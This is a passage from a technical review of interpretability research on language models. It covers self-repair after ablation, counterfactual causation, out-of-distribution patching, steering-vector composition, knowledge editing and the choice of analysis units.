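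McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a DeepMind model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers. For each layer, they compared how much its output directly contributed to the logit of the model's top answer with how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution, although it should have been at least as large because later layers may also depend on the missing output.

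A later attention layer often increased its push towards the answer. Some late MLP blocks, which normally push against the leading answer, also pushed less hard. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

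Because whole layers are large units and factual prompts are a narrow test, Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They found self-repair across several model families, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, later parts of the model overcompensated, and the model did better without the head. For some heads, there was no clear relation between the head's direct effect on the output and the effect of ablating it.

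They traced part of the effect to LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model converts it into logits. A head that agrees with the other parts makes the stream larger. Without that head the stream is smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. In their formula, S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation:

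change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

If the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect changes by −0.5 (all invented values), the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. It falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other head or neuron has responded. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that LayerNorm makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect in many layers.

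They also found a small number of neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3, because the subtraction disappears too. Different neurons do this on different prompts. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described attention heads that do this. Two of them, the negative name movers, account for 39 per cent of the self-repair in the indirect-object task. When the name movers are removed, these two heads attend less to the names and so suppress the correct one less, while the backup heads attend more to the names and copy them.

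A broader proposal is that the residual stream holds a rough guess at the answer, and each layer corrects some of the remaining error. If one head doesn't move the name, a later head corrects the error by moving it. As evidence, Rushing and Nanda observe that the backup heads also move names in ordinary text, without any ablation. But they note that induction heads don't seem to have such backups, so the idea probably doesn't apply to the whole model.

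In some models, layers correct each other even without an edit. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer partly reversed the one before it, mostly in the first two thirds of the model. The pattern appeared during training, and a layer's correction grew with the size of the previous layer's output. Removing one layer's output is therefore likely to change the next layer's output too. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so the pattern doesn't explain the original backup heads.

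Even those heads only partly fit their name. Wang and colleagues (2022) found that four of the eight behaved much like name movers. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2026) removed the name movers, three of those four had about the same effect as before. Other heads in the group did respond, including one that went from lowering the score by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24. Some of the disagreement may come from the ablation methods, since the earlier study replaced activations with averages and the later one used activations from actual three-name prompts.

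Rushing and Nanda warn that self-repair may partly be a side effect of putting the model into states that never occur in normal use. Gong and colleagues tested this for LayerNorm by holding its scaling factors at their normal values. The backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their increased effect, so rescaling accounts for only a minor part of the increase in these heads.

### Causes that single tests miss

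In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that these results follow from a weakness in the usual idea of a cause. Most interpretability experiments use a counterfactual test, in which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. Philosophers have long known cases where this test fails. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both rocks hit it at the same moment, and it shatters. The bottle would still have shattered if only one of them had thrown, so by the counterfactual test neither rock broke it.

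In overdetermination, several causes act at once and each is sufficient for the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect before another can, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle and Billy's then passes through empty air. Backup heads fit preemption because they move the name only when the name mover heads don't. Preemption is easier to find because a researcher can remove the known causes and search again. With overdetermination, testing parts one at a time doesn't reveal even the first cause.

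Mueller also points out that counterfactual dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Likewise, an early part of a network can shape a later part that matters, even if the early part doesn't have much effect on the output. A search that keeps only parts with an effect on the output will then leave out the early parts that shaped the later one.

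Mueller found an example in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. A published circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a feature for "the next number", but no earlier features leading into it. Mueller then searched for what activates that feature, instead of what changes the output, and found earlier features for particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The search also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflected the texts in the dataset more than how the model counts.

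Mueller answers the objection that missing a few parts is acceptable when there are so many to search by arguing that the omissions may be systematic, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. Another objection is that effects in a network are matters of degree, so each redundant part should still show a small effect. Mueller accepts that this is usually true, and concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. But researchers usually discard parts whose effect falls below a threshold, so they may still miss redundant parts.

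Chen and colleagues' later experiments on GPT-2 small support the practical worry. They identified connections in OR arrangements and found that removing one made little difference, while removing two that fed the same component made a larger one. These results don't show whether both connections were active from the start (overdetermination) or one took over from the other (preemption).

### Activations the model never produces

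Patching gives a part a value it has on some real prompt, but several patches together may create a combination that no prompt produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with a pair of activations that always lie within a circle of radius r. Taking the first value from the point (r, 0) and the second from (0, r), both on the edge of the circle, gives (r, r), which is outside it at a distance of r√2 from the centre. With n activations inside a ball of radius r, each taken from a different extreme point, the distance can reach r√n. For 100 activations, each within its normal range, that is ten times the normal maximum distance.

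Grant and colleagues found that three common methods can push activations outside their natural range: adding the average difference between two classes, rewriting activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping variables with distributed alignment search. Whether this does harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. It is harmless if the later layers ignore the unnatural part of the change, but misleading if the change triggers a computation that the model never uses on real inputs. In a tiny hand-built network, adding the average difference flipped the answer as intended. But for one input it did so only through a unit that is inactive on every natural input, so the experiment seemed to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't have.

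Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this can happen in language models. They planted extra pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an edit could activate them. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which edits had depended on them. In a task of choosing "he" or "she", when the planted pathways drove at least one neuron outside its normal range, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful swaps learned by distributed alignment search got most of their effect from those pathways. The search learns whatever swap gives the expected answer, and a swap that used the planted pathways was often easy to find.

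They next asked whether anyone could spot such false successes without knowing about the pathways. Measuring how far the edited activations lay from natural ones didn't help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, because the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. This is a problem for the remedy that Grant and colleagues tried, which trains the swap to stay near natural activations. Their training made the activations more natural without making the swaps less successful, but Grant and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee there are no hidden pathways.

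Liu and Chen had more success by checking the later layers. They kept each later neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version did better in some of these cases, but not reliably. Editing several parts at once could easily produce this difficult case, because each part receives a value that is normal by itself.

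The planted pathways show what can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it happens. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits relied on out-of-range neurons. In unmodified Qwen2.5, the figure was about 30 per cent for one kind of swap on subject–verb agreement, but the researchers had deliberately excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal from that search. Their check would also miss many combinations of in-range values.

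### Searching for combinations

Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts with a group of parts that researchers already consider important. It measures the effect of ablating each other part twice, once with the group in place and once without it, and ranks the parts by how much their effect grows. In the invented example, ablating B has no effect while A is present and an effect of 3.5 when A is gone, so the effect grows by 3.5, which equals the interaction. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of candidates, not the number of combinations.

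For indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the ranking identified the published backup heads with a score of 0.94, on the same scale from guessing to perfect. The best gradient method that looked only at the intact model scored 0.67. This test relies on the published labels, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues have reason to doubt three of them. Gong and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the labels. After removing the name movers, they froze the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so that these heads could not compensate. The model's score fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads.

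Outside this circuit the evidence is weaker. The ranking agreed with direct measurements of repair in 11 of 12 further tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected induction heads to an incomplete circuit always helped more than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it helped more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. Researchers also have to supply the first group of parts, so the method can only extend a known circuit.

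Chen and colleagues combined removal and restoration in one search. They ran both and compared the results:

- Connections found only by removal belong to AND arrangements.
- Connections found only by restoration belong to OR arrangements.
- Connections found by both are additive.

Chen and colleagues added this to three existing search methods and tested them on GPT-2 small, using tasks that involved identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparisons, and choosing between words like "themselves" and "herself". Removing the combined circuits from the model did more damage than removing ordinary circuits of the same size, which suggests that the ordinary search had missed useful parts. Circuits from different random starts also resembled each other more. Faithfulness was about the same, which they accept makes it hard to show a practical advantage.

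The labels are less reliable, because if one of the two searches returns a larger circuit, it will include additive connections that the other missed, and the comparison will misclassify them. Chen and colleagues made the two circuits equal in size to limit this. The proportions still depended heavily on the search method. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of all three types, while learned masks found mostly additive connections. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), which concerns changes to a model after its initial training, uses the same classification.

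Learned masks are another way to take combinations into account. A mask gives every part a switch, and training adjusts all the switches together. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, let each switch take any value between 0 and 1 at first and gradually forced it towards one end. They minimised the sum of two terms:

loss = mismatch with the full model's output + λ × number of parts kept

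Because all the switches act in the same run, the loss reflects the joint effect of everything removed. The method also works for answers several tokens long, which most circuit searches can't handle. But the second term still rewards removing redundant parts, and Mondorf and colleagues do not address completeness. In a test on four small programs compiled into transformers, the masks recovered every neuron of the known circuits. This test is easier than it sounds, since Vaidyanathan and colleagues found no interactions between single parts and the rest of the network in 99 of the 129 compiled programs of this type they examined.

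### Combining whole circuits

If a model reuses the same circuits for related tasks, researchers might explain a complex behaviour by combining circuits they already know. Mondorf and colleagues looked for such reuse in a 58-million-parameter transformer they had trained on ten ways of editing a string, such as copying it, reversing it or swapping its first and last symbols. They found a circuit for each operation and tested it on the others. The table shows how often four of the circuits produced exactly the right output.

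| Circuit found for | Copy | Repeat | Swap | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 99% | 0% | 16% | 10% |
| Repeat | 90% | 86% | 21% | 12% |
| Swap | 65% | 0% | 94% | 27% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 1% | 96% |

The circuit for repeating a string can also copy one, which makes sense because repeating means copying twice. The copying circuit can't repeat, so it lacks whatever makes the model start again. Mondorf and colleagues also combined circuits with set operations, such as a union, which keeps every neuron that appears in either circuit. They report that some combinations could perform tasks that neither original circuit could.

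This is encouraging evidence that circuits can sometimes be combined, but the conditions were favourable. The model was small, and its training data consisted entirely of operations designed to be combined. The union of two circuits is also larger than either one, so some of the gain may come from size alone. In ordinary language models, interactions between components are a further obstacle. The heads outside the indirect-object circuit helped or harmed the score depending on whether the circuit was present, and a second circuit could behave the same way.

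### Swapping several variables at once

A union shows that certain parts are enough for a task, but not what they compute. To test that, a researcher would have to swap several hypothesised variables at once and predict the result. For example, the researcher could run the network that adds three numbers on 1, 3, 5, but replace the sum of the first two numbers with its value from 4, 5, 6 and the third number with its value from 2, 2, 7. The output should be 9 + 7 = 16. If each swap works alone but the joint swap fails, either the network doesn't store the two variables independently or the combination has pushed it into a state that doesn't occur naturally.

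Distributed alignment search can in principle edit several variables at once, because it can reserve separate dimensions for each. There is little evidence yet that this works in a language model. The swap that Grant and colleagues write out changes one variable at a time, and Liu and Chen's planted-pathway tasks each have only one variable with two values. Causal scrubbing replaces many activations in a single run, but never in a way that should change the answer, so it doesn't provide this evidence either.

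## Can edits that change behaviour be combined?

Researchers use some edits to find circuits, and these edits test an explanation. Other edits are meant to change what a model does, for example by shortening its answers or replacing an outdated fact. People usually want to combine several of these edits, and doing so also tests how well they understand the model. If each edit touched only the mechanism for its own behaviour, the edits wouldn't disturb one another.

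When combined edits fail, the behaviours may share parts that nobody has mapped, or the editing tool may be crude. To tell these apart, researchers can keep the behaviours fixed and change only the strength, location or type of edit. If the edits then work together, researchers didn't need to understand the mechanism to solve the problem.

### Adding steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour one way. They usually average the activations over responses that show a trait, do the same for responses that don't, and subtract the second average from the first. The simplest way to steer several traits is to add all their vectors, in a formula that *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) gives before warning that the vectors often interfere:

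h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ

Here h is the activation at some layer, vᵢ is the vector for trait i, and αᵢ is its strength. A negative strength pushes the model away from the trait.

Two vectors shift each other's effect unless they are at right angles. Suppose the vectors for warmth and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) both have length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Someone who wants a warm model that doesn't flatter adds the first and subtracts the second:

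- Movement along the warmth direction: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4
- Movement along the sycophancy direction: 0.6 − 1 = −0.4

If two vectors of length 1 each control a trait and have a cosine of 0.6, adding one and subtracting the other gives each trait only 40 per cent of the intended push. Adding both moves the activation by 1.6 along each direction, which might be too far. When the vectors are at right angles, their cosine is zero and each push has its intended size.

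Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this pair of traits in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 Meta model. The scores are percentages.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, with separate coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

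For the last row, the researchers rewrote the activations in coordinates that give each trait its own axis, then set the value on each axis instead of adding a fixed amount. This recovered some warmth, but the model was still less warm than with no steering. The researchers partly blame their examples, since some showed both traits and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic. The two vectors may therefore overlap because the data mixed the traits, because the model does, or for both reasons.

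The angle between two vectors explains only part of their interference. The vectors for wealth-seeking and myopia (preferring immediate rewards) were almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.03. Yet the wealth-seeking score varied with the strength of the myopia vector by 0.57 on average, compared with 1.51 for pairs of closely related traits. Later layers may combine the two signals, or the strongest edits may have taken the activations outside their normal range. Setting values on separate axes reduced the variation from 0.57 to 0.22 and from 1.51 to 0.83.

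In another test, Ogasawara and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthful, non-toxic and unbiased answers at once. Adding the vectors lowered the score on a truthfulness test from 63 to 54 per cent, while setting values raised it to 84 per cent. Giving each trait its own axis did slightly worse than setting values, at 78.5 per cent. So plain addition failed on this task because of the steering method, since the researchers fixed the problem without learning anything new about how the model represents truthfulness.

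### How many traits can a model take?

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of steering several behaviours at once in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat on five sets of two-choice questions, covering myopia, wealth-seeking, agreeableness, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. They merged the five steering vectors into one in eight different ways, and only myopia still showed a substantial effect in the intended direction. Adding the merged vector generally had the opposite of the intended effect on opposition to immigration.

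Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better. Myopia and wealth-seeking then responded about as well as when steered alone, though the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of ordinary text and code fell by a few percentage points. Agreeableness and immigration responded weakly and erratically. Sycophancy had barely responded even when steered alone, so its failure here isn't evidence about whether vectors can be combined.

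Later studies tested many more traits. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing styles, such as rhetorical questions or a formal tone, and compared ways of applying two at once. The table shows how much lower the average trait score was with two vectors than with one, and how coherent the text was. Both scales run from 0 to 100, and the researchers wanted coherence of at least 75.

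| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: trait loss | Qwen2.5-7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: trait loss | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the vectors perpendicular, then add | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Use different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average the vectors at their tuned strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal length, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
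| Average at equal length, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

With four vectors, most methods produced little or no sign of the requested styles. This is partly because averaging four perpendicular vectors of equal length leaves each trait with a quarter of the strength it would have alone, compared with half for two vectors. Subbiah and colleagues found that coherence rose as they averaged more equal-length vectors, so they suggested increasing the strength with each added vector. They also ran the four-vector test on summaries and emails, where many single vectors had already lost some of their effect.

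Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested every pair of 19 personality and style traits in Qwen3-8B. They counted both traits as kept if each scored at least 50 out of 100 and neither fell more than 20 points below the best score it reached on its own. They also separated traits that the model shows by default from those that appear only with steering.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Both kept | One dominates | Both weakened |
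|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both traits are defaults | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One trait is a default | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Neither trait is a default | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| Total | 171 | 64 | 67 | 40 |

The 40 worst failures all involved two traits that needed steering to appear. One likely reason is that a default trait doesn't depend on its vector, so interference between vectors weakens it less. Zeng and colleagues added both vectors at the same layer and at the highest strength they had tested. They didn't compare the results with random vectors of the same size, so two traits might weaken because they share a mechanism or because adding both vectors disrupts the model. They describe their claims as behavioural rather than mechanistic.

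Unrelated traits seem easier to combine. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that combining nearly perpendicular vectors for "inventive" and "nervous" produced both traits, with a predictable side effect on carelessness. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, steered four models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to answer briefly and in another language. They added the language vector at an early layer and the brevity vector nearer the middle. Both vectors worked at once, but on average less well than asking for a short answer in that language. One example they list as successful, a German answer about vaccination, contains basic grammar mistakes.

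Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may need to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. Applying them at separate layers isn't enough, because Subbiah and colleagues got incoherent text that way. The two groups' results may differ because of the traits they chose or how strongly they applied the vectors. *SYNC* (2026) also warns that adding vectors moves the activations a long way, which risks harming the model's general language ability and limits how many vectors can be combined.

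More elaborate tools adjust each vector as the model writes. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, trained small gates that set each vector's strength according to the current activation and the other edits. This worked better than constant strengths or prompting, and preserved more of the model's general knowledge. But *ORBIT* (2026) points out that learned methods need retraining whenever the set of traits changes, and proposes rotating the activations to avoid this. With gates, researchers can manage interference by training against it, without knowing where it comes from.

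### Rewriting facts in the weights

Researchers use weight edits mostly to replace facts. These edits are permanent, whereas a steering vector works only while someone is adding it. Researchers often describe an MLP block as a memory with keys and values (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). The first half of the block turns the incoming activation into a pattern of neuron activity, the key k. The second half multiplies this key by a weight matrix, W, and adds the resulting value, Wk, to the residual stream. For a prompt like "Paris is located in", the key at "Paris" might produce a value that leads the model to answer "France".

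To change the answer, an editor finds a value v* that leads to the new one and then alters W so that the key for Paris, k*, produces it. The simplest such change is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ / (k*·k*)

The key k* now gives exactly v*, but the edit also moves the value for any other key k by a fraction (k*·k)/(k*·k*) of the same change. If both keys have length 1 and their dot product is 0.1, the other fact's value moves by a tenth of the edit. One such shift may not change an answer, but shifts from many edits add up. If 1,000 edits each move a value by a tenth of an edit's size in unrelated directions, together they move it by about √1,000 × 0.1 ≈ 3.2 times the size of one edit.

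ROME, a 2022 editing method, uses statistics about many other keys to limit these leaks. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers and can write many facts at once. Both still damage models when researchers apply edits one after another. *Beyond Memorization* (2025), a study of medical knowledge editing, reports that LLaMA models scored 0.0 on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics after 100 successive MEMIT edits.

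AlphaEdit (2025) kept most of the models' general abilities in the same test. It takes a sample of keys for knowledge that should stay the same and allows only changes to W that have no effect on those keys. In the formula above, this means removing the part of k* that overlaps with the protected keys before making the change. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) explains that the protection is imperfect because a finite sample only approximates what needs protecting, so small unwanted changes still build up.

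The original AlphaEdit tests stopped at 3,000 edits, according to *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026). *HiEdit* (2026) compares selected answers from Llama-3-8B after 2,000 to 20,000 edits. In these examples, models edited with AlphaEdit and other methods often produced broken text or lost their edits, especially the earlier ones. HiEdit's own method, which learns which layers to edit for each fact, still gave correct and fluent answers after 20,000 edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) instead reports averages after 300 and 6,000 edits, and most earlier methods performed poorly after 6,000.

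Stricter tests can also detect damage after far fewer edits. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well edited models followed instructions that depend on the new facts. Its method scored 67.3 per cent after 20 successive edits to Llama-3.1-8B and 59.2 per cent after 40.

The collapse after 100 MEMIT edits was therefore mostly due to MEMIT's method, since AlphaEdit avoided it with algebra and a sample of keys, without needing an account of how the model uses a fact after retrieving it. The cause of the later failures is less clear. Either a perfect map of what each weight does or a larger sample of protected keys might prevent them.

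### Edits of different kinds

Developers may also want to compress a model so that it needs fewer computing resources, or make it forget something it learned in training. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien et al., 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) tests whether knowledge editing, compression and unlearning still work when combined. It covers 417 combinations, using three editing methods, three unlearning methods and four kinds of compression, with the main experiments on Llama-3 8B. The researchers applied each pair in both orders and used ten batches of 50 edited facts.

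They calculated two measures from the success S of an intervention in each order:

order-free error = 1 − max(S_AB, S_BA)

order sensitivity = |S_AB − S_BA|

The first shows how much is lost even in the better order, and the second shows how much the order matters. The table converts some of their figures back into edit success, where 1 means every edited answer was right. LoRA, one of the editors, trains a small set of added weights.

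| Combined with editing | Editor | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning by gradient ascent | LoRA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unlearning by gradient difference | Fine-tuning | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Unlearning by RMU | Fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Unlearning by RMU | MEMIT | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Compression by GPTQ (4-bit) | Fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Compression by AWQ (4-bit) | MEMIT | 0.93 | 0.92 |
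| Compression by Wanda (25% of weights removed) | MEMIT | 0.95 | 0.71 |

The most useful comparison is between the two fine-tuning rows for unlearning, which differ only in the unlearning method. Gradient difference makes unwanted text less likely while training the model to keep its other predictions. RMU disturbs the activations for inputs about the unwanted topic. The order of editing and unlearning mattered a great deal with gradient difference and hardly at all with RMU, so the conflict came from the method, not from an unavoidable overlap between the edited and removed knowledge. Gradient ascent, which only makes the unwanted text less likely, often damages the whole model, so its complete failure in one order is weak evidence about mechanisms.

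Compression often weakened edits, even though it is meant to leave behaviour unchanged. Removing weights generally worked better before editing than afterwards. Among methods that store the weights with fewer bits, editing first worked better for GPTQ, while compressing first worked better for AWQ. Kolbeinsson and colleagues suggest that compression may alter how models encode knowledge, but they didn't examine the models' internals to check.

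A test of general knowledge did not detect most of this interference. When MEMIT was combined with Wanda, the score on that test was the same in both orders, but edit success differed by 0.24. The small losses of general ability in some steering studies are therefore weak evidence that the edits did not interfere with each other.

### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

If understanding a mechanism is the way to better edits, it should help to edit a fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching that restores a signal:

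1. They added noise to the subject of a prompt. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
2. They put back the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers.
3. They measured how much of the lost probability returned.

They then used ROME to write a false answer into each of several layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse when tracing found more of the fact there. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

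ROME succeeded more than 96 per cent of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation in success for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted success poorly for other editing methods and other measures of success. Hase and colleagues tried to match editing more closely to tracing by erasing facts, strengthening them, or editing with the same noisy prompts that tracing uses. Tracing then explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in success.

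They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that some happen to. An edit in one layer could then override what the others contribute. Tracing may correctly show where the information passes without showing the best place to change it. The finding counts against using this kind of tracing to guide edits, but a fuller account of the mechanism, including what later layers do with the fact, might still help.

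In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) later tested whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is located. They repeated an experiment that used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, then steered the model towards truthful answers by editing those heads. With ordinary steering vectors, editing the chosen heads worked far better than editing random ones, as expected if truthfulness is located there. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, edits to the chosen heads and edits to random heads both worked about as well as retraining all the heads' output weights. For five of 24 single heads picked at random, editing that head alone was enough.

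The original difference therefore came largely from a weak editing tool, which happened to suit the heads the probes had chosen. Those heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may still have a special connection with truthfulness. But since many heads can control the same behaviour, a successful edit may bypass the normal mechanism, as it did with Liu and Chen's planted pathways. Wang and Veitch steered only one behaviour, so they didn't test whether edits to different heads would interfere with each other.

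## Which unit of analysis is the right one?

Wang and Veitch edited attention heads, but individual heads may not correspond to separate functions in a model. Every circuit, hypothesis and edit depends on a choice of unit, and researchers have tried units ranging from whole layers to single directions.

### From layers to learned features

Google's Gemma 2 2B shows how quickly the number of units grows as they shrink.

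| Unit | Number in Gemma 2 2B | Native to the model? | How easy to describe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 26 | Yes | Hard, because each layer does many things |
| Attention head or MLP block | 234 | Yes | Some heads have clear roles, but blocks rarely do |
| Neuron | 239,616 | Yes | Disputed |
| Subspace (one or more directions) | No fixed number | Researchers choose or train it | Depends on the concept used to find it |
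| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 425,984 in one published set, 1,703,936 in a larger one | A second network learns it | Often easy, but with gaps |
| Piece of the weights | Depends on the method | Partly, since the pieces add up to the real weights | Too early to say |

Coarse units make the search short. A researcher can ablate all 234 heads and blocks one at a time, and could even test all 27,261 pairs, whereas the neurons form about 28.7 billion pairs. The model has no ready-made list of directions to test, so distributed alignment search needs a hypothesised algorithm to train against. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of directions, but the list comes from the autoencoder rather than the model being studied, and another training run may give a different one.

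Using larger units shortens the search, but each unit then contains a great deal. One MLP block in Gemma 2 2B has 9,216 neurons, so finding that the block matters rarely explains much.

Many recent models have another possible unit between the block and the neuron, the expert. In these mixture-of-experts models, each MLP block consists of many smaller networks, the experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee found in *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) that neurons inside experts respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in ordinary blocks do. They proposed whole experts as the unit of analysis and used an automatic method to describe hundreds of them.

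Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues reviewed the main kinds of mediator, the internal parts through which an input affects the output, in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024). They argued that the best kind depends on the goal of the study. This is sensible advice, but it leaves open how researchers would notice a bad choice.

### Circuits that recur and circuits that are specific

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) proposed two checks that researchers usually don't run. A circuit should be consistent, meaning that mostly the same units matter across examples of a task, and specific, meaning that it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

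The researchers used six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and easy and hard school science questions. They tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10 per cent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once with single neurons.

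On 200 further examples per task, they ablated the circuits by setting their units to zero. They report three measures:

- Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If an example's circuit has 24 parts and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5 per cent.
- Necessity compares the circuit with a random set of the same number and types of units. It is the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit, as a fraction of the model's normal accuracy.
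- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits.

For example, suppose ablating the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average. The difference is only 5 points, so the addition circuit is not very specific to addition.

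The researchers scored units with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP). RelP also uses gradients, but it treats the model's non-linear steps as fixed multipliers, so it needs only one backward pass.

| Measure | Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
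| Specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and blocks recur across examples, but when they are found with EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit damages a task almost exactly as much as ablating its own. Ablating a neuron circuit harms its own task far more than other tasks, but hardly any of the neurons in one example's circuit belong to the circuit for the whole task. Mean ablation gave the same pattern.

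Part of the overlap between the coarse circuits in the two Gemma models arises because the models have few MLP blocks. These blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. The top 10 per cent of 234 parts is 24 parts, and there are only 26 MLP blocks. Any two circuits that each contain 24 of those blocks must share at least 22, whatever the tasks are. The Llama and Qwen models have many more heads, and their circuits for two tasks shared only about half of their combined parts. But their specificity gaps were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points, so the small number of blocks in Gemma can't be the whole explanation.

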